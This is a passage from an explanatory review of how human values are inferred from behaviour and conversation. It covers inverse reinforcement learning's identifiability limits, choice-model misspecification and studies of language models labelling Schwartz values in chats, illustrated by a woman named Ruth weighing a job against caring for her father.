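Even among users, a few people may dominate the data. Suppose that, of 100 users, ten send 90 messages each and the other ninety send 10 each. Each group sends 900 messages, so an average over all messages gives the ten heavy users as much weight as the other ninety combined. Researchers can fix this by averaging within each person first, then across people. If they know the users' ages and backgrounds, they can also give more weight to underrepresented groups. Neither correction provides information about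 people who never use a chatbot, or who use one only for spreadsheets.

### Three explanations of the same behaviour

These difficulties are familiar from survey research, and better data can reduce most of them. The choice model raises a different problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't show what someone wants, however much of it an observer sees.

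Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

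Now take everything Ruth would ever do, and define a reward function that gives 1 point whenever she does what she in fact does, and 0 points for anything else. At least three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly:

| Explanation | What Ruth wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 point for each thing she does, 0 for anything else | She always picks the action with the most points |
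| Anti-rational | −1 point for each thing she does, 0 for anything else | She always picks the action with the fewest points |
| Indifferent | Nothing: every action is worth 0 | She follows fixed rules that produce her behaviour whatever she wants |

All three predict that Ruth turns down the job and visits her father on Sunday. Since they agree about every situation, no further observation could distinguish them. The last row also generalises, because a planner that ignores the reward function is compatible with any reward function. Behaviour alone therefore can't even rule out that she wishes her father harm.

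The other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward doesn't change which option is best, so it doesn't matter that behaviour can't reveal the scale. Watching someone in a room with a blue rug would show whether they avoid rugs or red things. But the ambiguity between what someone wants and how they plan remains in every room, and it can do harm. Whatever a helper does for Ruth, there is some reward function, consistent with all her behaviour, under which the helper falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst helper could.

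### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show why we can't rule out the anti-rational Ruth by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists often do when they reject contrived theories. They first define an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Any explanation that fits can be used to compute Ruth's behaviour, by running the planner on the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour.
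2. Each of the three explanations in the table can be built from a description of her behaviour with a few extra lines of code. So they are all about as short as an explanation can be.
3. The explanation we would accept, in which Ruth loves her father, wants the promotion and misjudges some things, has to contain more. It must specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Anchoring is one example. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include details like these.
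4. The accepted explanation is therefore longer than the absurd ones, and a preference for simplicity counts against it.

A separate argument applies when someone has already found the right explanation of Ruth's behaviour. Reversing both the reward function and the planner gives a second explanation, in which Ruth wants the opposite of what she really wants and pursues it exactly backwards. This explanation predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple as the true one, because it adds only two minus signs.

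Some steps are more secure than others. The first two, and the reversal, follow if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly, as ordinary ones can. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation is longer. They support this by pointing out that judgments of rationality vary between cultures and individuals, and that centuries of attempts have produced no simple rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour. The reversal does not depend on this conjecture, so someone who rejects it still can't use simplicity to tell love from hatred.

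In one of their examples, which is closer to ordinary life, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat it, but Bob has been betting as if he holds them. Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confident manner, that his hand is better. These motives are opposites in this hand, but her call fits both. An observer can't tell which she has without knowing what she believes about the cards, even though neither motive would make her bizarrely irrational.

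Nobody would seriously conclude that Ruth is anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must be using assumptions they didn't get from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they are about what counts as acting sensibly and which wants are plausible. The result therefore shows that inferring values, by any method, requires assumptions as well as data, not that values are unknowable.

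### What a slightly wrong choice model costs

Even if the observer assumes that people broadly pursue what they want, the details of its choice model will still be wrong, since nobody has a complete theory of human decisions. How much this matters depends on which details are wrong.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows mathematically that a learner that assumes perfect behaviour can't tolerate any error in that assumption. But a learner that uses the exponential choice model will still identify the best course of action as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. If the learner has to rank all the courses of action, the only error it can tolerate is a wrong value of β, the person's assumed reliability.

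None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate, the rate at which a person gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose moving would cost Ruth time with her father now, and the benefits of the new job would come in five years. If she discounts the future by 5% a year, those benefits count for 77% of their full value, and her refusal implies that she values them at less than 1.3 times the lost time. If she discounts by 20% a year, they count for 33%, and she could value them at three times the lost time and still refuse. An observer who assumes 5% when her rate is 20% could badly underestimate her ambition.

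*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that any error in the discount rate, however small, can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. In the 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct results.

This happens because large rewards and penalties can cancel out. For example, a person might get a reward of 95 for entering a room and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. If they discount by 5% a step, the penalty is worth 95 when they enter, so the two cancel and don't affect what they do. At 4%, the penalty is worth 96, which gives them a slight reason to stay out. If both amounts were a million times larger, that reason would outweigh everything else they care about. An observer who assumes 5% can't tell whether the reward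 and penalty exist.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also mislead. Suppose we observe someone choosing family over career 51% of the time. With β = 1, this implies a reward gap of 0.04 in favour of family. If the true figure is 49%, the gap is 0.04 in favour of career, so a two-point error reverses the inferred preference. The person hardly cares either way, so the mistake might do little harm. But Skalse and Abate's measure of error ignores how strongly a person cares overall, so it counts this reversal as the largest possible mistake.

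Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also found that a tiny error in the choice model can lead to a huge error in the inferred reward, but their construction placed the person's biases on exactly the actions the observer saw. They then showed that, under certain conditions, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the choice model. Roughly, the main condition is that once an option loses appeal as some reward increases, it never regains it as that reward increases further. In simulations, and with people playing a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the choice model didn't lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

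Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown how often Hong and colleagues' condition holds, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify a single true reward function, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The two sets of results are still compatible, since they show that a nearly correct choice model often works in practice but guarantees nothing in the worst case. The worst case seems somewhat less threatening for values, because a researcher who looks for ten or nineteen familiar values has already excluded most of the strange reward functions it depends on. Skalse and Abate mention this type of restriction as a possible solution, but warn that the true reward function has to be among those that remain.

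Simulations suggest that effort should go into modelling people's irrationality correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that were told the type of irrational behaviour with learners that always used the exponential model. Using the wrong model caused far larger errors than the irrationality did. One simulated person was short-sighted and walked to a small reward nearby because they couldn't see the larger one further off. A learner that assumed the person had seen both inferred that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

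An observer can also be wrong about what else the person could have done or said. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys the product in the flashy package because they couldn't properly assess the cheaper one. A robot that assumes they compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes they had, judged by their true reward, and the robot updates towards the opposite of what they want. In conversation, speakers often lack options that an observer might assume they have. Ruth may be unable to say "I don't want to spend my forties as a carer" to anyone who knows her father. An observer who thinks she chose not to say it will take her silence as evidence of devotion.

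### Can added assumptions about psychology help?

If observers need assumptions, psychology might supply good ones. Researchers can build known biases into the choice model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list several attempts, including models of people who take risk into account and people who weigh the near future too heavily. But they doubt that anyone will ever have an error-free model of human behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

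It is hard to know which bias is at work. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but ends up working through the night and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the paper would take. But an observer who assumes the student overvalues short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and a machine trying to help based on that belief might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

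Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the biases from data, using simulated people who navigated a grid. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This wasn't enough, since someone who always seeks the reward and someone who always avoids its opposite still look alike. They tried two further assumptions. One was that people are close to optimal. The other was that the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks and can use those tasks to learn how the person plans.

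Both assumptions ruled out the absurd explanations, and learning the biases could give better results than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network that learned them planned so imprecisely that its errors outweighed the method's gains. That 2019 result reflects the limits of the networks more than those of the assumptions, and with better networks the gains might outweigh the errors. It is also realistic to assume that an observer knows some of a person's wants in advance. Most people want to avoid pain and to see their children safe, and an observer could learn from those cases how a person's talk relates to what they want.

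### Can people point out their own mistakes?

People also comment on their own behaviour. Remarks like "I shouldn't have snapped at him" or "I keep putting it off" seem to separate what they want from what they do. *New year, new research agenda post*, an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, uses the example of a smoker. A model that predicts the smoker well will include a desire for cigarettes. But the smoker may want anyone who models them to treat that desire as an addiction, not a true preference. The essay proposes that a system should adjust how it infers values to fit such wishes, then repeat the process.

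This is an advantage of talk over silent behaviour, because few actions express how a person wants others to interpret what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that it settles the matter. People have blind spots about their own biases, and their assessments of their own values can vary with something as trivial as the order of the questions. In one study they cite, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If Ruth's account of her mistake depends on which friend she tells first, it isn't conclusive evidence of what she wanted.

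Her account can still be good evidence. People only need to be right about their mistakes more often than they are wrong, and an observer needs some idea of when they are likely to be wrong. That is still an assumption about psychology, but researchers can test parts of it, for example by asking people about the same decision several times, in different ways, and months apart.

### Shared understanding

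People understand one another fairly well without any theory of planners and rewards. Ruth's friend doesn't consider that Ruth might be anti-rational, and she would probably agree with Ruth's other friends about what is bothering Ruth. Armstrong and Mindermann take such agreement as evidence that people share normative assumptions. An AI system that acquired the same assumptions could presumably understand people about as well as a friend.

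Language models are an obvious candidate because they learn from an enormous amount of text in which people explain each other's behaviour. The essay on the Alignment Forum objects that a system that imitates what people write about values learns the output of human thinking, errors included, and doesn't separately learn what people would want if they weren't making those errors. This seems right about pure imitation. But the text also includes many examples of people criticising each other's errors, so a model may learn much of how people distinguish those errors from what they value, even if nobody can write the rule down.

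The shared assumptions may also not extend across cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A model that learned mostly from American writing might interpret an Indian daughter's decision to stay near her father as sacrificing her own wishes, when staying is what she wants. Agreement among readers would not reveal this mistake if they all came from the same place.

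### Do words break the tie?

Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies to speech as well as silent behaviour, so we can't solve it by asking Ruth whether she is anti-rational. Speaking is something people do, and a complete description of her behaviour already includes every answer she would give. The three explanations in the table predict her words as well as her actions, so an anti-rational Ruth who wants to be misunderstood would say exactly what the real Ruth says.

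Words can break ties between more realistic explanations, provided that the observer has a choice model for speech. Suppose Ruth has declined the job, and the observer considers two explanations. Either she puts family first, or she puts career first and lost her nerve. She was equally likely to decline in both cases, so the decision leaves the observer at 50% for each. Then she says, "I should have gone. I was just scared." The conclusion depends on how the observer thinks people talk about their decisions (the numbers are again invented):

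| Assumption about speech | Chance of the remark if she puts family first | Chance if she lost her nerve | Belief that she lost her nerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| People mostly admit their mistakes | 0.1 | 0.4 | 80% |
| People say this to console an ambitious friend | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |
| People say the reverse of what they feel | 0.4 | 0.1 | 20% |

The first assumption is usually the most reasonable, and people rely on something like it every day. The second is quite plausible if the friend has just given up a career of her own. We can dismiss the last as a general rule, but only because we already assume that people usually talk in order to be understood. We couldn't work out which row to use from a transcript of the dinner, though someone who knew both women might have a good idea.

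## How are values identified in a piece of conversation?

Someone has to decide which values Ruth's words express before an observer can weigh them as evidence. Researchers used to do this by hand or by counting value words from a dictionary, and most now give the text to a language model. All three methods require dividing the conversation into passages, tracking whose values are in question, labeling each passage, and deciding how much each label should count.

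### From a transcript to a value profile

In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) describe a system that builds a separate value profile for each of a person's relationships. A single message rarely reveals a value, so they split each chat history wherever nobody wrote for two hours. In early trials, a cut-off of less than an hour broke discussions into fragments, and one of more than four hours merged unrelated discussions. The exact cut-off had little effect on the final scores, which moved by less than 0.08 on average on a five-point scale when they split three chat logs again using gaps from half an hour to twelve hours.

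The language model then reads each whole unit but rates only one speaker. Ruth's "Then I'd go" makes no sense without her friend's question about her brother, but the question isn't evidence of what Ruth values. People also talk about third parties. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pupil who writes in a diary that a friendly classmate has the goal of becoming a pilot. A dictionary method counts "friendly" towards the pupil's benevolence and "goal" towards their self-direction, although both words describe the classmate.

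For each of the ten Schwartz values, the model gives a rating from 1 (the speaker rejects it) to 5 (the speaker strongly demonstrates it), or records "no data". Models easily mistake silence about a value for rejection of it. Koo and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, which is small enough to run on their university's servers, so that private messages didn't have to go to an outside company. At first, 38% of its ratings were 1s. For the same conversations, only 3.4% of the ratings from GPT-5.2, a stronger model, were 1s, and it recorded "no data" in more than two thirds of the cases that Gemma rated 1. Adding an explicit warning about this error to Gemma's instructions cut the number of 1s by about half.

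The model also gives two scores from 0 to 100. One is for how revealing the unit is overall ("insight"), and the other is for how strongly the text supports each rating ("evidence"). The system combines them into a weighted average:

weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight ÷ 100) × (evidence ÷ 100)

score for a value = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ sum of weights

The sums include only the units that have a rating for that value. When the evidence is equal, the most revealing unit counts five times as much as the least revealing one. Koo and colleagues chose this ratio because people in their trials found the resulting profiles more accurate.

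Here are three of Ruth's lines, each labelled by hand as a separate unit. She said the first two to her friend and typed the third to the chatbot.

| Line | Insight | Ratings (evidence in brackets) |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd be good at it, and nobody has ever asked me to run anything." | 50 | Achievement 4 (70); power 4 (30) |
| "Dad fell twice last month. You don't leave your father with strangers." | 75 | Benevolence 5 (80); conformity 4 (50) |
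| "I've organised my life around other people for ten years, and I'd like to decide this one for myself." | 100 | Self-direction 5 (90); benevolence 2 (40) |

Two lines relate to benevolence. The remark about her father has a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the message to the chatbot has a weight of 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40. Her score is therefore (0.64 × 5 + 0.40 × 2) ÷ 1.04, or 3.85. An unweighted average would be 3.5.

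Someone else could reasonably label these lines differently, for example by counting her ten years of organising her life around other people as strong evidence for benevolence, whatever she wants now. The average also hides a large difference between what she told her friend and what she told the chatbot, which is a reason to keep a separate profile for each listener.

Weighting also does nothing when a value has only one rating, because the weight cancels out. Ruth scores 4 for both power and achievement, each from a single reading, even though the power reading is doubtful and the achievement reading is better. Koo and colleagues partly address this by requiring at least ten units per relationship and reporting a margin of error for each score. But the margin depends on how much the ratings vary, so it wouldn't reveal the error if a model misread every unit in the same way.

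### Starting from a theory

Rating Ruth on Schwartz's ten values is top-down because the possible labels come from a theory. For years, the main obstacle to this method was a lack of labelled examples for programs to learn from. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built an early large collection, *VALUENET*. They searched a database of everyday social situations for words related to the ten values, then had online workers judge whether each situation promoted a given value, worked against it or had nothing to do with it. The dataset contains 21,374 scenarios and includes only labels on which at least three of four workers agreed. Classifiers trained on it, whose scores are now mainly of historical interest, got between 55% and 67% of the labels right. The one that scored 67% identified none of the scenarios that worked against a value.

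A scenario label also doesn't show what a speaker values. Cancelling a holiday to look after a sick parent promotes benevolence, but a person who did so can talk about it with pride or with resentment.

ValueEval, a shared task held in 2023, used texts closer to what people say when they explain themselves. Research teams competed to identify the values behind arguments, each of which could have several labels. The task grew out of a 2022 collection of about 5,000 human-labelled arguments, which *EAVIT* (2025) credits with first setting out the task systematically. Values are easier to identify in arguments than in conversation because an argument states a position and a reason for it, while Ruth's reasons are spread over a dinner and mixed with small talk.

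Language models have largely removed the need for training examples. A researcher can put a definition of each value in the prompt and ask the model for ratings, as Koo and colleagues do. Switching to a different theory of values only requires changing the definitions.

### Letting the categories emerge from the text

A top-down method can't find a value that isn't on its list. Schwartz's theory divides Ruth's sense of what a daughter owes her father among benevolence, conformity and tradition, though she may experience it as one thing. Bottom-up methods instead derive their categories from the language.

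The psycho-lexical approach comes from psychology and assumes that people develop words for the differences between individuals that matter to them. Researchers collect value words, measure many individuals on each, and look for groups of words whose scores rise and fall together. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the approach by using language models to generate and measure the values, with language models also as the subjects. The five broad values it found were social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Some were close to Schwartz's values, with social responsibility correlating at 0.65 with benevolence and self-competence at 0.66 with achievement. Rationality had no close counterpart, as its highest correlation was 0.47. A bottom-up method can therefore find a category that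 an established list lacks, but human conversations might produce quite different categories.

Another approach is to have a language model name the value in each passage in its own words, then cluster the names by similarity of meaning. For Ruth, it might return "duty to a parent", "recognition at work" and "making my own decisions". Anthropic used this kind of method to build a taxonomy of the values its chatbot expresses. Free naming keeps details that a fixed list would discard, but the categories depend on which conversations are included and how finely the researcher divides the clusters. This makes it hard to compare two people unless their conversations go through the same analysis.

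Clustering by meaning also groups values differently from the psycho-lexical method. It puts "independence" and "self-reliance" together because the words have similar meanings, whether or not people who care about one tend to care about the other. Researchers still need measurements from many people to learn whether they do.

### Scoring people's own statements like survey items

Generative Psychometrics for Values, a method from Ye and colleagues, uses a language model to extract statements from what a person has already written. It assumes that the person agrees with these statements, whereas a questionnaire would ask people to rate ready-made ones.

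1. Cut the text into chunks of at most 250 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.
2. Have a language model turn each chunk into short statements that make sense on their own. The researchers call these perceptions. One of Ruth's might be "Wants to make the decision about the job herself."
3. For each statement and each value, have a second model, ValueLlama, estimate whether the statement is relevant to the value. If it is, the model estimates the probabilities that the statement supports and opposes the value.
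4. Subtract the second probability from the first. If the model gives Ruth's statement a 96% chance of supporting self-direction and a 1% chance of opposing it (invented numbers), the score is 0.95. Scores run from −1 to 1, and if the statement is ambiguous, the value gets no score.
5. Average the person's scores for each value.

ValueLlama was trained partly on items from 44 psychological questionnaires. On 200 items about values it hadn't seen, it judged relevance correctly 90.0% of the time and the direction of support 91.5%, compared with 79.8% and 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. But these were questionnaire items, which psychologists write to be clear, and 146 of the 200 supported the value, so always answering "supports" would have scored 73% on direction.

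The extraction step did fairly well on ordinary writing. In the extended version of *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024), four annotators trained in psychology checked 88 statements that GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted from 20 blog passages. On average, they judged that 89.7% of the statements expressed a value and described the blogger accurately, and that the model had extracted 93.8% of the statements it should have.

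The main test on people used 791 blogs. Across 48,888 statement-value pairs, 86.6% of the scores pointed in the same direction as the blogger's average for that value. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that the method measures something stable about each blogger. However, most statements in blogs support most values. Based on the counts in the extended version, a rule that always guessed the usual direction for each value, whoever the blogger was, would have been right 84.5% of the time. The 86.6% agreement is therefore weak evidence about individuals, especially since each statement also contributed to the average it was compared with.

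The other checks are also weak. As in earlier surveys, men scored higher than women on achievement, power, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, and women scored higher on benevolence and universalism, but none of these differences was larger than 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. For the same value, correlations between the researchers' scores and those from an established dictionary of value words ranged from 0.00 to 0.14. The dictionary may be the worse measure, given its mistakes in cases like the diary. But without questionnaire scores for the bloggers, we can't tell which method was closer to how they described their own values.

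The bloggers' average for conformity was about −0.42, while their averages for the other nine values were positive. This might mean they disliked rules, or just that people seldom write about rules they're happy to follow. If the second explanation is right, even perfect labels would give a misleading profile of their values.

### How often human readers agree

Researchers usually check labels against human judgments, but people often disagree about values in text. In *VALUENET*, workers choosing among three answers agreed 64.9% of the time. Their kappa was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

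More recent studies have found similar or lower agreement on harder tasks. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues collected 1,000 short Russian texts and had two people independently choose the main Schwartz value in each, using a guide to the definitions. The two chose the same value 62.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), six experts identified the most prominent values in 12 interviews about the hopes and worries of people from China. Their agreement was only 0.389 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The studies used different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the interviews are the closest to a conversation like Ruth's.

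Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, studied the disagreement on a larger scale. They collected 32,370 sets of ratings from 1,079 Americans on 5,211 social media posts, using the nineteen-value version of Schwartz's theory. Agreement was low overall but varied by post and value. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it thought it strongly expressed concern for others, and nobody thought it expressed tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Some took it as a reminder to be humble about what they assume of others.

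Epstein and colleagues argue that differences in how people read a post are legitimate, so a majority vote discards information. They adapted a language model to each person using a few of that person's ratings. People agreed with the model's predictions 66% more than they agreed with each other, on a measure of how similarly two raters rank the posts.

This works well for predicting what a reader will see in a post. But some readings are better than others for learning what Ruth values, because she knows things about her father and her past that aren't in the transcript. Koo and colleagues asked the speakers to judge the system's conclusions instead of having outsiders check the labels, citing both this kind of private knowledge and the privacy of the messages. The same calibration method could be used to learn how a speaker interprets her own remarks, though it would also learn her blind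 spots.

### Where language models go wrong

Chetvergov and colleagues tested how well 20 models label values in their Russian texts. The best model's first choice matched the reference label 85.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% for individual human annotators and an average of 68.3% across all the models. The annotators had definitions of the values, while the models received only the names.

These figures probably overstate how well models would do on ordinary conversation. The researchers started with more than 70,000 texts and kept ones on which two other language models had already agreed, choosing the clearest examples of each value. At least one of two people supported the reference label for 95% of the texts, but both did for only 61.1%.

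*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that, on social media posts, a language model given definitions of the nineteen values came closer to the annotators' consensus (typical error 1.45) than individual annotators did (1.74). Epstein and colleagues, however, found that an unadapted model agreed with individual people even less than they agreed with each other. Both results can be true because a labeller that avoids extreme ratings can stay close to an average without being a good guide to how any one person would read a post.

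About half of the errors in the Russian study (50.9%) were between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, twice the share expected from the models' general preferences for certain labels. But many confusions ran mostly one way:

| Value in the text | Label the models gave | How often | How often in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
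| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

A model that makes the first mistake might read a demand for equal access to health care as being about kindness. Errors like these don't cancel out over a long conversation. Across all the texts, they inflated the share of openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and reduced that of conservation by 3.0. In Ruth's case, a model that tends to read tradition as conformity could mistake her love of a custom for fear of what the relatives will think.

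When a model's first choice was wrong, its second or third choice matched the reference label 67.7% of the time, so it seems sensible to allow several labels per passage, as Koo and colleagues do.

### Changing the model, the language or the culture

Different models make different mistakes. One model in the Russian study labelled universalism as benevolence in 80% of cases. Another labelled most of the texts about pleasure as about novelty, while a third made the opposite mistake almost as often. Models from the same family were no more alike in their errors than models from different families, so the results of checking one model can't be assumed to hold for others in its family.

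Averaging hides some of the differences between models' ratings. Koo and colleagues compared 12 models on 245 of their own conversations with four groups of friends. Two models' ratings of the same unit differed by 0.84 points on average, a large gap on a five-point scale. When the ratings were combined, though, the models ranked a person's ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was lowest, at 0.69, for the group with the fewest conversations. The models could still share the same errors.

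Models also disagree about whether a passage expresses any value. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) used two models to label the morals that people in several languages had drawn from stories. GPT-4o found none of Schwartz's values in 35.9% of the morals, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found none in 4.8%. The two models still ranked the values similarly by frequency, with a correlation of 0.87. A claim that Ruth expresses benevolence more than power is therefore safer than a claim that 40% of her messages express benevolence. Researchers who switch models partway through a long study could also mistake a difference between the models for a change in the speaker.

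Both models found Schwartz's values in nearly all the morals that a language model had written. This matters for chatbot conversations because the chatbot's replies may express values more recognisably than the user's messages do. If Ruth's chatbot tells her that her independence matters and she types "I suppose so", a careless labeller could record independence as one of her values because of what the chatbot said.

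It's harder to say how much language and culture affect the labels. Chetvergov and colleagues used only Russian texts and a single prompt that named the values in English, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difficulty came from the language and how much from the task. Ye and colleagues warn that the annotators who checked their extracted statements came from similar backgrounds and might have missed the same things. Researchers could test whether a remark like "You don't leave your father with strangers" means something different in another culture by having people from inside and outside that culture label the same conversations, then asking the speakers which readings were right.

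## What do people's conversations with one another show?

Ruth sounds like a devoted daughter when she talks to her friend over dinner, but tired of arranging her life around others when she types to a chatbot. She would probably sound different again in messages to her brother and to her manager. Koo and colleagues built Value Faces to measure such differences in messages people had already sent, and then asked the senders whether they recognised the results.

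### Demonstrated values

Koo and colleagues use the term *demonstrated values* for the values a person expresses within one particular relationship. The idea builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1959 described social life as a performance. As Koo and colleagues summarise his account, people choose different "fronts" for different audiences, and the self that others see depends on the whole scene, including the person's role and the setting. Ruth might be brisk with a trainee in the hospital pharmacy and hesitant with her father's consultant an hour later, without faking either.

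Earlier computational studies of self-presentation mostly tracked style, such as how polite or formal people are with different audiences. Demonstrated values are instead about what people prioritize. For example, a woman might defend her own judgment to a colleague but defer to her mother on the same question, while being polite to both.

Eighteen people each contributed between three and seven chat logs from iMessage, WhatsApp, Discord and Slack, for a total of 79. As in the previous section, the system split each log at two-hour silences and had a language model rate the participant on Schwartz's ten values. It produced a separate profile for each log, so someone who uploaded chats with her mother, her boss and two groups of friends received four profiles.

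### Matching conversations to relationships

If people express different values in different relationships, the values in a conversation should give some clue to the speakers' relationship. For each relationship, the researchers averaged the value ratings from 70% of the conversations and drew test conversations from the rest. A program then assigned each test conversation to the relationship whose average it most resembled, using only the value ratings and not the words.

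The program was right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for guessing. It beat guessing for 16 of the 18 participants, and the effect persisted when the researchers redrew the test conversations 100 times. They report the result as an odds ratio of 2.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.48. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so what doubling them means in practice depends on how many relationships there are to choose from:

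| Relationships | Right by guessing | Right with doubled odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% |

With four relationships, the program would still be wrong three times out of five. A single conversation contains little information, so this error rate doesn't mean that the profiles are poor. One day's temperature is similarly weak evidence of which month it is, even though January and July reliably differ.

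It's less clear that the program was picking up values. One participant scored high on achievement in a Discord group about speedrunning, which means finishing video games as fast as possible. He attributed the score to what the group talked about, and anyone who joined in would probably score high there. The test may also have been too easy, because the researchers randomly split the conversations between building the profiles and testing them. Two chats about the same exam, a day apart, could be used one for each. Building the profiles from earlier months and testing them on later ones would be a harder test, and would show whether the differences last.

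### Checking the profiles against people's own accounts

A consistent pattern could also come from quirks of the labelling, so Koo and colleagues compared the profiles with what participants believed about themselves. Before seeing any results, each participant rated up to ten statements of the form "I show more of this value towards one person or group than towards another", giving 174 answers in total. When participants took a side, it matched the direction the system had inferred 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

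The odds ratio here, 1.78, measures something different from the 2.00 in the matching test. The odds that the participant gave a higher answer rose by a factor of 1.78 for each extra standard deviation between the ratings in two relationships. If a participant is 50% likely to agree with a statement when the system finds no difference, the chance would be 64% if it found a difference of one standard deviation in the stated direction, 76% if it found two, and 36% if it found one in the opposite direction.

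The system chose statements about the largest differences it had found. Four relationships make six pairs, which gives 60 possible comparisons across ten values, and the 71.2% comes from the largest of these. Koo and colleagues defend the choice by pointing out that people judge small differences in their own behaviour badly, so a disagreement about one wouldn't show whether the person or the system was wrong. That's reasonable, but it leaves the smaller differences in each profile untested.

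Koo and colleagues also checked whether the ratings reproduced Schwartz's circle. Across 5,869 conversations, neighbouring values had an average correlation of 0.26, and opposite values had an average correlation of −0.17. The instructions weaken this support because they named Schwartz's theory and required all ten ratings at once, so the model could have drawn on descriptions of the circle in its training data.

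The model also rated some values far more often than others. It rated self-direction, stimulation and conformity in over 94% of conversations, but universalism in only 21% and tradition in 18%. A participant's score for tradition is therefore based on a small share of their conversations.

### Where the profiles went wrong

The interviews were more informative about the model's errors than the statistics were. The model took jokes literally. It gave one man a low score for universalism with his mother because of a joke, and the apparent threats and religious language in another participant's chat came from a running joke about *The Exorcist*. The model also misjudged motives. It attributed one participant's hard work on a group task to concern for the group's welfare, but he said he just wanted to get it done.

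Sometimes the label fitted but meant something unexpected. One participant's benevolence towards a close friend appeared to rise over time, and he associated this with growing formality. The two friends showed affection by teasing each other, and he thought the friendship would be better with less benevolence. Another participant found that "security" referred to her cautious wording in one work relationship and to her worries about data privacy in the other.

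Several participants dismissed errors like these as isolated and still found the overall differences plausible. That makes sense for a misread joke. Misreading the teasing friendship is more worrying, because a model that mistakes politeness for care could underrate people's closest friendships in every conversation.

Some participants also changed their minds. One said some results were the opposite of his answers, then read the conversations behind those results and decided he couldn't dispute the logic. A woman was surprised by her high self-direction with her boss, then realised how much freedom the boss gave her. These may be real insights, but people can also be talked into a plausible account of themselves. Researchers could test this by showing some participants profiles with the relationships swapped and seeing whether they accept those too.

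The system missed many important conversations because they were spoken or never uploaded. One man texted his friends but called his father about anything substantive, and another participant did much of his talking over voice chat. The system would also have missed Ruth's dinner with her friend. Participants chose which chats to upload (the consent of the other people in them is a separate problem), and in pilot sessions several people admitted holding back the most sensitive ones. The profiles may therefore be least complete for the relationships in which people express their values most strongly.

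The participants were also few and mostly young, with a median age of 19.5, and all were current or former university students. The study shows that the method can detect differences between relationships in a group like this, but not how large those differences are in the general population.

### One value structure or several?

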